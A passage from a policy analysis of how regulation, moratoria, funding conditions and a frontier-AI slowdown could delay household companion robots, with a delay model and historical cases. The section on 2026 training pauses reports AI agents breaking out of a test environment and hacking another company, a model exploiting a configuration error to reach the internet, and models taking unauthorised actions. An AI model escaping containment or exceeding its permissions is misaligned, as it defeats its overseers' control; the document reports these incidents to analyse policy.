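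Robots might also replace human care, even if they behaved perfectly. Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006) that robots in aged care would probably leave older people with less human contact, because managers under financial pressure would use them to save on staff.

Delay can also give governments time to write rules. This was the stated purpose of California's moratorium on chatbots in toys, according to *California State Senate Passes Bill to Keep Kids Safe*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. But the extra time helps only if governments use it, and a legislature that has passed a ban may feel less pressure to write the standards that should replace it.

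### Reasons against delay

Many countries have too few care workers. Japan's health ministry estimated in 2024 that the country would need about 2.72 million care workers in 2040, about 570,000 more than it had in 2022. If a useful robot arrived five years late, many people who are now 85 would not live to use it. A robot that met the household target would fill only part of this need, because the target covers light duties but not washing or lifting.

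Isolated people might gain more. Nordqvist cites the World Health Organization's estimate that about one person in six experiences loneliness, and points out that for someone recently bereaved, the alternative to an AI companion may be no company at all rather than an ideal human relationship. Nordqvist and the Sparrows are mostly discussing different situations, so their arguments conflict less than they seem to. The same robot could provide company on an otherwise empty afternoon or take away human contact by replacing a nurse's visit, depending on who pays for it and what they cut.

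The other common objection is that rivals won't stop. Restrictions can cause displacement, the movement of restricted work to other firms, countries or product types. This objection is much stronger against limits on research than against rules about what companies may sell. A country's research limits bind only laboratories within its borders, so foreign competitors can carry on, whereas its sales rules bind foreign and domestic makers equally and so give foreign makers no advantage there.

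### What trials of companions have found

Researchers have tested some of the factual claims in the arguments about dependence and loneliness. In *The Psychosocial Effects of a Companion Robot*, Robinson, MacDonald and colleagues (2013) randomly divided 40 residents of a New Zealand care home into two groups. For twelve weeks, one group had two hour-long sessions a week with PARO, the robotic seal, while the other did the home's ordinary activities. Loneliness fell significantly in the PARO group compared with the other group.

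Any pleasant new activity might have had this effect. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, controlled for this by giving some people a PARO with its robotic functions switched off. Their ten-week trial covered 415 residents with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities. Residents given the working robot looked at it and talked to it more than those given the switched-off version. But on a standard questionnaire about agitation, neither group differed from residents who received only usual care. The robot's movements and sounds evidently held people's attention, but the trial gives much weaker support for larger benefits.

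Trials of chatbots are more relevant to conversation. In an experiment that Nordqvist describes, 296 first-year university students spent two weeks messaging a supportive chatbot, texting a randomly assigned fellow student or writing a short daily diary entry. Loneliness fell more among those who texted a fellow student, and the chatbot did no better than the diary. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards.

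The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. If the students were divided equally, each group had about 99. At the usual 5% significance level, an experiment of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 × √(2 / 99), or 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting half that difference would have taken about 390 students in each group. The result also may not apply to a housebound person of 90, who has fewer potential friends nearby than a first-year student. Still, it suggests that putting lonely people in touch with each other could be a cheap alternative to the robot.

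Longer and heavier use may have different effects. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks, randomly assigning each to text or one of two voices, and to a type of conversation. Those who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less with people. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

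A 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries examined whether social chatbot use or isolation came first. According to Nordqvist, increased use of social chatbots predicted greater emotional isolation on one measure. On a broader measure, people with fewer social connections later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict weaker connections. The researchers advised caution because parts of the analysis were exploratory.

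Together, these studies give a reason to monitor heavy users but little reason to ban companions for all adults. None of them tested anything close to the household target. The household trial wouldn't show how a robot affects a family's other relationships either, because its judges rate only moments of conduct. A robot could pass and still leave a grandmother less inclined to phone her sister. To find out, researchers would have to follow households for about a year and compare those given robots with those given visits from people and those given no new company.

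### Rules for products

A safety rule allows a product once it meets certain conditions, so any delay is a side effect of compliance. A rule meant to delay keeps a product off the market, or prevents research, even when the people involved take every precaution. Most laws now in force are safety rules.

China has the most detailed rules for AI companionship. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, gives the full text of the measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to providers that offer the Chinese public continuing emotional interaction with an AI that imitates a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't involve such interaction.

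The measures mention text, images, sound and video but not robots, but 段 and colleagues regard children's companion toys as a typical physical product with this kind of emotional interaction. On that reading, the measures might not cover a robot that only fetched things and gave reminders. They would probably cover the household target, because it has to keep up a relationship with each resident.

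Several of the duties would be awkward for such a robot. It would have to remind users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use, but when a robot is always in the house, there is no obvious moment when use begins. It could not act as a virtual relative for a child, so its maker could not sell it as an older brother. Providers also need separate consent before they train models on sensitive personal information from users' conversations. If a robot can learn a family's habits only by being in their home, this rule will limit how much of what it learns the maker can pass on to its other robots.

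Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) notes that China's measures encourage providers to expand into care for children and companionship for elderly people. Providers must submit a safety assessment when they launch a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The first assessment could delay the product, and the second could delay common use if it finds problems. The requirement would hardly affect a laboratory demonstration. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) suggests that internal research would probably fall outside the rules because it isn't offered to the public.

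Provincial officials review the assessments every year and can inspect a provider that failed to carry one out. App stores have to check the paperwork, and users can complain. The fines are small. Even when a breach has harmed somebody's life or health, the maximum is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), or one and a half times the price of 1X's NEO humanoid. An order to stop the service would matter far more, especially for a robot that can't talk without its maker's servers.

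Critics in China object that the rules are unclear. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, find weaknesses in the definitions and the description of who counts as a provider. The second weakness matters for robots because one company may build the body, another supply the language model and a third run the service. 董 and 汪 think officials can fix the problem by adding a list of examples to the general definition and giving direct and indirect providers different duties.

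A separate Chinese measure from spring 2026 affects research by requiring ethics review for AI work, with an additional review by outside experts for some high-risk systems. One high-risk category is research on human-machine systems that strongly influence people's behaviour, emotions or health, and 段 and colleagues think companion robots may fall directly into it. Organisations must carry out their own review before the expert review, which could slightly delay a laboratory demonstration. The measure waives the expert review when another approval process already includes ethics, which reduces duplicate work for companies.

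The European Union's AI Act (2024) restricts one of the six social abilities, reading signals. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers robots, and it binds both the companies that sell these systems and the organisations that use them. A robot in a care home could try to tell whether a resident was sad, but generally not whether a nurse was. In a family home, the ban would cover a cleaner employed there but not the family, because only the cleaner is at work.

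Outside workplaces and schools, the Act allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. Once the high-risk duties apply, makers will have to document and test a system before selling it, so the duties will mainly affect products. The Act exempts most research before sale, but not tests in real-world conditions. A trial of the household target in twenty European homes would therefore need a national regulator to approve its plan. Regulators could find breaches by examining documents and following up complaints, and a company that breaks the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover.

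A robot could still be tactful under the Act's restrictions on inferring emotions. The Act doesn't count pain or tiredness as emotions, and it doesn't cover what a robot infers from somebody's words alone, so a robot could react properly when a nurse said that she had had a terrible day. European rules may also become stricter. 段 and colleagues report that some members of the European Parliament want to list AI companions explicitly as high-risk, and that Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion app, €5 million.

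California regulates the companies that offer companion chatbots. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a first law, SB 243, and in the same week vetoed a broader bill on children's chatbots (Axios, *California's next AI chatbots fight*, 2025). SB 243 requires operators to tell users who might otherwise be misled that they are talking to a machine, and to take precautions when users express suicidal thoughts.

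In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after a California teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026), the law requires operators to assess risks and, in some cases, to notify parents when a child threatens self-harm. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that it also requires independent child-safety audits.

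The legal definition of a companion chatbot is broad enough to include some robots, although neither law is written for them. It covers any AI system that talks in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition exempts a stand-alone smart speaker only if it doesn't sustain relationships or tend to provoke emotional responses. The household target would not qualify for this exemption because it is meant to sustain relationships.

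These duties would delay a product for as long as it takes to arrange the audits and parental controls. Audits can reveal a breach before anyone is hurt, and people who have been harmed can sue. The cost will fall hardest on small makers, like the one behind Jibo, and OpenAI's public support for SB 1119 is consistent with large companies being able to afford it more easily. But exempting small makers would be risky, because a toy from a small company can harm a child just as badly. China's ethics measure offers another solution by letting smaller companies use shared review centres.

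### Moratoria

California's moratorium on chatbots in toys is the clearest case of a rule meant to cause delay. Senator Steve Padilla's original bill covered toys for children under 18, but the age limit had fallen to 16 by the time the bill reached the governor (Padilla's office, *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*). Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 (The Straits Times, *California enacts new curbs on social media for children*).

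The version of California's ban in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) prohibits anyone from making or selling a toy that includes a companion chatbot. Under the ban, a physical product counts as a toy if a company designs, makes or markets it for under-16s to play with. The ban begins on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *California AI Toy Bill Brings Software Behavior Into Product Safety* (2026), and expires on 1 January 2031. New York legislators have proposed a similar ban lasting five years.

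The ban clearly covers a talking teddy bear. It might also have covered Moxie, the table-top robot that helped children practise social skills, if a court had decided that this practice was play. It would not cover a household robot for the whole family, even if the children played with it every day. Ana and Ben expect the household robot to go on sale in 2041, ten years after the ban ends. The law would therefore have no direct effect on their date unless California widened it to cover other products and kept it in force for much longer.

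Breaches should be fairly easy to find, because anyone can buy a toy and talk to it over several days. But a software update could add a chatbot after the sale, so inspectors would have to test old toys as well as new ones. Companies would also probably shift to products the rule doesn't cover. They could sell nearly the same machine as a teaching aid, or market it to adults and leave parents to give it to their children.

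Critics object that the ban treats careful and careless makers alike. The National Law Review points out that content filters, parental controls and time limits would not make a banned toy legal. Makers can comply only by removing the abilities that make the toy a companion. The California Legislature's analysis lists the California Retailers Association and the Civil Justice Association of California among the bill's opponents. Supporters can reply that no accepted standard yet shows which of these toys are safe, and that the ban has an end date. This defence is reasonable for four years, but it would be much weaker in 2031 if nobody had written the standard by then.

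The philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants a far broader moratorium for a different reason. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. The ban would cover robots as well as software. He fears that conscious machines could suffer, and that people could copy them in enormous numbers before anybody noticed.

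Metzinger's proposed moratorium would delay a laboratory demonstration only if work toward the household target risked creating consciousness. The target itself doesn't require consciousness, because the judges assess only the robot's conduct. But a developer might decide that a robot needs a detailed model of its own body and mental states to deal well with people, and Metzinger considers such self-models central to consciousness.

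There is no agreed test for consciousness, so it is hard to see how an inspector could prove a breach of Metzinger's ban. The ban would still have some effect on projects that openly aim at consciousness. For other projects, inspectors could look for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness, such as the 14 listed in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023). The theories disagree, so the ban might stop a large part of AI research or almost none, depending on how strict the inspector was.

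Kathleen Richardson and Erik Billing launched the Campaign Against Sex Robots in 2015. Richardson argued that such robots would reproduce the unequal relation between buyers and sellers of sex and encourage people to treat women as objects. A ban on sex robots would bind makers, sellers and importers, and customs officers could enforce much of it. It would stop products and therefore their common use, but it would barely affect the household target, which has no sexual function. Some developers might lose income that could have paid for better skin and touch sensors.

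Danaher, Earp and Sandberg objected in *Should We Campaign Against Sex Robots?* (2017) that the campaign had not shown that sex robots would cause the harm it predicted, and that different designs might avoid that harm. One reply is to ban only the designs that most people find indefensible. In 2018 the US House of Representatives passed a bill against importing childlike sex dolls and robots, but it did not become law. A narrow ban like this has better support than a general one, but it also has less effect on the development of social robots.

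### Conditions on public money

Governments can also slow research without banning it, by refusing to fund it or by attaching conditions to grants. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, already asks applicants about AI in an ethics self-assessment, and the Commission can reduce a grant if researchers break the ethical requirements. These requirements are meant to make research acceptable, so any delay is a side effect, whereas withholding all grants for companion robots would delay their development deliberately.

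Both approaches bind only the people who accept the funding. They can cover physical robots if the funder chooses, and they mainly affect the laboratory demonstration. A funder can check progress reports and visit laboratories, but it may miss work that researchers have renamed. Research on how a robot hands a cup to a frail person can look much like research on how it hands a part to a factory worker.

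Withdrawing public money could noticeably delay the household target, even though total spending on robots would hardly change. Private investors put more than forty times as much into humanoids in 2025 as the US National Science Foundation had requested for robotics research in 2024, but little of that private money pays for safe contact or home trials.

But it would do so by removing some of the work that makes robots safe. Companies might still sell talking humanoids to families at about the same date, with worse touch and less testing. Conditions on funding seem better suited to addressing worries about dependence. For example, a funder could require researchers in every trial of a companion robot to record and publish how much time residents spend with other people. This would add little delay and give legislators evidence they now lack.

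### Slowing general AI

Robots get much of their social judgement from general AI models, so slowing the development of those models could affect robots even if no policy mentioned robots. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, by which they mean AI systems that do AI research. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi stresses that the letter asks for preparations that would make a slowdown possible later, not for a slowdown now.

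An early count found that the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, though they included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. These percentages don't measure support among researchers very well, because they compare signatures with LinkedIn's figures for all employees, and because people who agree with a letter often don't sign it.

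Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why the signatories want a government involved. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two laboratories would each gain 3 points if both slowed down and 2 if both raced. If only one raced, it would gain 4 and the other would gain nothing. Whatever the other does, each laboratory gains more by racing, so both race and end up with 2 points instead of 3. If they agree to slow down and one keeps the agreement, a penalty of more than 1 point for racing makes keeping it the better choice for the other. If inspectors catch only half of the breaches, the penalty has to exceed 2 points.

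The letter doesn't bind anyone, and the tools for detecting a breach don't exist yet. The usual objection is that a pause would give China the lead. Some experts reply that countries could verify each other's limits, as they do in nuclear arms control (Fortune, 2026). Others object that the letter is too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted by thezvi, calls the letter "decent by the standards of 2024" but doubts that security measures and oversight could control machines that improve themselves.

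In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. One of his reasons was that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes his estimate that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He wants outside evaluators to work permanently inside AI companies, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally an agreement that includes other governments.

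Only the first step has made much progress. Anthropic has committed to accepting the evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to do the same. The evaluators would have access similar to that of employees, so they could notice a breach during training, not only after a model's release. They would not have such access to a robot company. Amodei's reasons also concern cyberattacks and loss of control, not families becoming too attached to a robot.

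Governments have been much less enthusiastic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei himself says that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on the advanced chips China can buy. That may reassure American politicians, but it makes China less likely to agree. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and a slowdown could protect the companies already in the lead. This conflict of interest is a reason to want outside evaluators, but it doesn't justify dismissing the risks.

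In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents the five principles as a minimum and opposes a broad federal law overriding the states. His opposition could matter more for robots than the principles do, because such a law might also cancel state restrictions on companion products.

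Slowing frontier AI development would mainly delay the laboratory demonstration, because models' social judgement would improve more slowly and AI might give less help to robotics research. Robot makers could still use existing models, and nobody could take back those with openly available weights. A slowdown would matter most if fixing these models' remaining social mistakes, such as those they make with several people in the room, required a much better general model. If the main obstacles were instead the need for better robot hands and long trials in homes, it would matter least.

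### The options compared

| Option | Purpose | Who is bound | Physical robots | Milestone most affected | How a breach comes to light | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules on human-like interaction | Safety | Providers serving the Chinese public | Not named; companion robots probably covered | Product | Yearly reviews, inspections, complaints | Unclear definitions |
| China's ethics review | Safety | Organisations that develop AI | Companion robots probably covered | Laboratory demonstration | Internal and expert review | Duplicates other checks |
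| EU limits on inferring emotions | Safety | Sellers and users of the systems | Yes | Product | Regulators, complaints | Restricts a skill that tact requires |
| California's SB 243 and SB 1119 | Safety | Operators of companion chatbots | Yes, if they keep up relationships | Product | Audits, lawsuits | Costs small makers most |
| California's toy moratorium | Delay until 2031 | Makers and sellers of toys | Only toys for under-16s | Product | Buying and testing toys | Bans careful makers' toys too |
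| Metzinger's moratorium | Delay until 2050 | All researchers | Yes, if they might become conscious | Laboratory demonstration | No agreed test | Nobody can detect consciousness |
| Ban on sex robots | Permanent ban | Makers, sellers, importers | One type only | Product | Customs, market checks | Harm not shown |
| Conditions on grants | Safety | Researchers who take the money | If the funder chooses | Laboratory demonstration | Reports, visits | Doesn't reach private research |
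| Withheld grants | Delay | Researchers who would have applied | If the funder chooses | Laboratory demonstration | Checks on relabelled projects | Cuts safety work first |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Option to delay later | Nobody yet | Only through general models | Laboratory demonstration | Tools still to be developed | Rivals may not join |
| Amodei's proposal | Delay | AI companies that volunteer, then others by agreement | Only through general models | Laboratory demonstration | Evaluators inside companies | China may not agree; leaders may benefit |

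## Estimating how much time a slowdown would gain

A two-year ban will rarely delay the household robot by exactly two years. The delay may be shorter because the ban will probably apply to only some of the firms developing the robot, and those firms can move projects abroad or continue any work the ban allows. Once the ban ends, better chips and language models may also help them recover part of the lost time. But the delay can be longer than two years if teams break up, investors leave or the government extends the ban.

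### From the length of a ban to the length of a delay

Suppose that firms responsible for 60% of the effort toward the household target stop for two years. (All the inputs in this example are invented.) With λ at 0.5, as in the funding example, the remaining 40% of the effort still yields 0.4^0.5, or 63%, of the usual output, partly because the firms that stopped had been duplicating some of the others' work. In two years the field does 1.26 years' worth of work and falls 0.74 years behind, so the robot arrives about nine months late. The general formula is

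delay = D × [1 − (1 − c)^λ] × (1 − k)

D is the length of the ban, c is the share of all effort that stops, and k is the share of the lost time that developers make up afterwards. If they make up a third of that time, the delay falls from 0.7 years to 0.5.

The value of c can be much smaller than the restricted firms' share of the effort. Suppose half of the work they were meant to stop continues anyway, because engineers join foreign competitors or managers relabel projects as factory robotics, which the ban allows. Then c is 30%, and the delay is only four months.

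The formula also treats all firms as interchangeable. If the leading firms stop and the others need two years to reach the same point, the delay could be close to two years. If only a few of the 150 firms in China that make similar robots stop, the delay could be close to zero. A ban that interrupted a year-long trial in homes could add further delay, since the developer might have to recruit new families and start again.

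### Catching up afterwards

In research on pausing AI development, "overhang" means the progress that becomes available all at once when a pause ends. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes one researcher's search for overhang in several hundred graphs of technological progress, taken from a database with 135 entries, mostly on costs and production, and from 21 case studies. The researcher looked for a steady trend that was interrupted by an outside event, such as a war or a regulation, and then followed by unusually fast progress because the technology's inputs had improved in the meantime.

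Only the land speed record came close. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and it did not resume in a significant way until 1963. By then private buyers could get jet engines developed for aircraft, and a jet-powered car broke the record. Speeds rose extremely fast for two years, but stalled again without quite returning to the pre-war trend. Optical fibre produced a graph of the right shape, but this was because one new generation of cables needed three technical changes at once. When Prohibition ended in the United States, people drank less than they had before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. Participants in a LessWrong discussion of the findings, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, considered the US navy between the wars as a possible second case. But the size of a navy depends mostly on international politics, and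 no other great power's navy followed the same pattern.

This is good evidence against a dramatic surge after a ban, but much weaker evidence against a modest recovery. If a field regained three months of a nine-month delay over several years, the change would hardly be visible on a graph.

A comment on the AI Impacts blog also objects that progress in many technologies depends on research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may depend mostly on computing power, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. One answer is that AI developers are among the main buyers of advanced chips, so a pause in AI would slow progress in chips too. Fast cars, by contrast, made up almost none of the market for jet engines.

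Language models would keep improving during a ban on household robots, because robot makers are only small customers for them. Robot makers are much more important customers for robot hands and touch sensors, so a ban would probably slow progress on both. After the ban, developers could therefore expect to catch up in social judgement but not in handling people and objects.

We can get a value for k from the earlier example, in which general AI does half a year's worth of the remaining work every year. Robot developers and general AI together complete 1.5 years' worth of work each year. At that speed, they take 0.49 years after the ban to make up the missing 0.74 years' worth, which shortens the delay by a third. If governments slowed general AI at the same time, robot developers would lose some of this help.

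### How a delay can outlast a ban

AI Impacts also offers some explanations, which it calls speculative, for why catch-up is so rare. When a temporary ban is about to end, the coalition that won it still exists, while the industry that opposes it has less money and influence than before. Investors take a ban as a sign that the technology won't be the next big thing, and they can move their money quickly. Students choose other fields and experienced people change careers, and both groups take longer to win back than investors do.

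In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences backed a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Most work resumed after scientists agreed on strict guidelines at the Asilomar conference in 1975. Regulators have since relaxed some of the rules, but the rules are still stricter than before the halt and could slow later work.

Regulators also have little reason to lift restrictions early. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that people blame regulators for approving something that goes wrong, but rarely for refusing something that would have helped. During the covid pandemic, nobody ran a challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, until several vaccines had passed ordinary trials. Earlier challenge trials might have made vaccines available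 more than a month sooner.

Evidence from robotics is mixed on whether teams survive. Edinburgh's AI department had shrunk to four academics by 1979, but at least nine researchers from Europe's rejected robot-companion project stayed together on a much smaller budget. Neither group faced a ban, and a ban might have frightened investors more than a lost grant did.

Suppose that after the two-year ban, funding for the whole field returns to only 80% of its old level for five years. Output in those years is 0.8^0.5, or 89%, of normal, so the field loses another 0.53 years. The total delay rises from 0.74 to 1.27 years. If every firm had stopped during the ban, the total would be 2.5 years, longer than the ban.

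### Restraint that lasted and restraint that leaked

These calculations assume that firms can be made to stop. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people routinely hold back technologies that promise large rewards, though some people think this is impossible. Her examples include nuclear energy, fracking and genetically modified food. She reports that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Useful technologies can also be slow to develop when nobody opposes them. Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think, and that countries often arrive at similar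 restrictions without a treaty.

Her list shows that restraint is possible, but not how often it works, because she doesn't count the attempts that failed. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* is more systematic. It collects cases in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. Researchers have investigated three so far: geoengineering, nuclear power and challenge trials. AI Impacts acknowledges that it is often unclear who could have captured the gains, so the temptation may have been smaller than the total benefits suggest. A robot maker would be paid for every robot it sold, so it would probably be harder to restrain.

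Restraint has lasted in human reproductive cloning, another of Grace's examples. Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and many countries soon banned cloning people. California adopted a five-year moratorium in 1997 and replaced it with a permanent ban before it expired, which is a reason to doubt that the state's ban on chatbots in toys will end on schedule in 2031. The United States has no federal ban on human cloning, and the United Nations declaration of 2005 is not binding. Yet nobody has shown that a cloned baby exists, even though Chinese researchers announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys. Restraint on human genetic engineering has also lasted, despite a scientist in China who edited the genes of babies and was imprisoned for it.

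Human cloning was easier to restrain than household robots would be. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so doctors had strong medical reasons to refuse, and few people want a clone when other fertility treatments exist. Bans on human cloning also left most animal research alone, and companies now clone pets, horses and cattle. Similarly, a ban on robots in homes could succeed completely while companies kept improving robots in warehouses.

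Restraint has only partly held for geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts puts the possible benefits at $1–10 trillion a year and the cost at $1–10 billion. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the proposal to 1974 and the end of the taboo on researching it to 2006. The editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. But small advocacy groups have continued to stop outdoor experiments, and nobody has used the technology to cool the planet.

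The taboo on geoengineering research depended on what climate scientists thought of one another, so one respected person could end it, whereas cloning bans are backed by laws and criminal penalties. Geoengineering researchers also published papers despite the taboo much sooner than they ran physical experiments. If robotics followed the same pattern, researchers would first get around a ban by studying social behaviour in simulated homes, while a trial with twenty families would be hard to hide.

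Nuclear power shows how restricting a product can also slow research. Until about 1970, the cost of building plants fell as the industry gained experience. After that, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants and small design experiments, so engineers had fewer chances to learn. If robots have to learn about families by living with them, a ban on sales would take away many of the homes they could learn in. The ban could then delay the laboratory demonstration too, even if the law doesn't mention it.

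Grace also questions whether rivals always have a reason to race. In her simplest model, building a weapon uses up one unit, and a side with more weapons takes the other side's ten units, so both sides build, just as two AI laboratories would both race if nobody penalised them. She then adds a 50% chance that building destroys everything both sides have. A side that builds alone can now expect −1 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = −1, which is worse than the zero each side gets if neither builds. The argument works only if the danger is large. If the chance of disaster were 5%, building alone would bring −1 + 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 8, and both sides would have a reason to race again. Hardly anyone thinks a household robot could ruin the company or country that built it, so Grace's model gives a much stronger case for slowing the most powerful AI than for slowing social robots.

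### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026 two leading AI companies stopped some of their own work for safety reasons. OpenAI did so in the summer because its agents had broken out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and because early evidence suggested that its coming model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack abilities. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August, when new security requirements were in place, but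 some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

Anthropic's pause followed three incidents in which its models had taken unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that most of this training had resumed with a new monitoring system, but that some environments were still paused pending a manual review or a better monitor.

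OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training all its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

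These pauses show that a company will stop valuable work at short notice when it has a specific problem to fix and can decide when to restart. A multi-year halt in robotics would meet neither condition, because nobody could fix in eleven days the worry that lonely people will become attached to robots, and the companies would not control the restart.

The pauses were also too short to test most of the factors that determine a long delay. Staff had security work to do and no reason to look for other jobs, and investors could expect training to resume soon. OpenAI's two full pauses totalled 25 days. Even a complete stop to progress in social judgement for that long would have left a model failing 17.3% of episodes in simulated homes instead of 16.5%, assuming failures otherwise halved every 12.6 months.

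The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic provide some evidence about whether a slowdown would cover every company. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its summer pause days after Anthropic insisted that it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic had already weakened its promise to pause training of models it could not control, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Outsiders learned of Anthropic's partial pause only after most of the training had resumed, and OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had restarted three weeks earlier. Companies that agreed to a two-year halt would want to know much sooner than that whether their rivals were still observing it.

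### How much of the work a halt would cover

No published figure gives each country's share of work toward the household target. This estimate assumes that the United States does 30% of it, China 50% and everyone else 20%. With λ at 0.5 and no catch-up, a two-year halt in the United States alone would delay the robot by 0.33 years, and a halt in China alone by 0.59 years. A joint halt would delay it by 1.11 years, more than the 0.91-year sum of the separate delays, because neither country could fill in for the other.

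A joint halt is unlikely under current policy because President Trump has rejected a slowdown in AI and China treats humanoids as a source of growth. Work that American or Chinese firms had to stop could move to Korea or Japan, where public budgets for robot AI are growing. Product safety rules could still spread between countries without a treaty, as Grace expects, but they would not halt research.

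The next table shows how many years of delay a two-year halt would cause, for different shares of effort stopped and values of λ. It leaves out catch-up after the halt and any lasting damage to teams or funding.

| Effort stopped | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Coverage has the largest effect on the delay. Raising it from 30% to 100% adds about 1.7 years at λ = 0.5, while raising λ from 0.25 to 0.75 at 60% coverage adds about 0.6 years, and making up a third of the delay removes only 0.2 years. The last firms to join add delay far out of proportion to their size. At λ = 0.5, going from 90% to 100% coverage adds as much delay as going from 60% to 90%. The formula probably exaggerates this effect, since it implies that 1% of the effort would still produce 10% of the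 output, and a few small teams could not run trials in hundreds of homes. Still, the effect explains why supporters of a halt care so much about firms that refuse to join.

### Funding and delay together

A two-year halt by firms with 60% of the effort adds 0.7 years at every funding level. With more funding, the field loses more work during the halt but makes up the loss faster. The table adds the halt to the earlier funding cases, with F = 5, W = 15 and λ = 0.5.

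| Funding | No halt | 60% stop for two years | The same, with a third caught up | Everyone stops for two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 26.2 years | 26.9 years | 26.7 years | 28.2 years |
| Present | 20 years | 20.7 years | 20.5 years | 22 years |
| Double | 15.6 years | 16.3 years | 16.1 years | 17.6 years |

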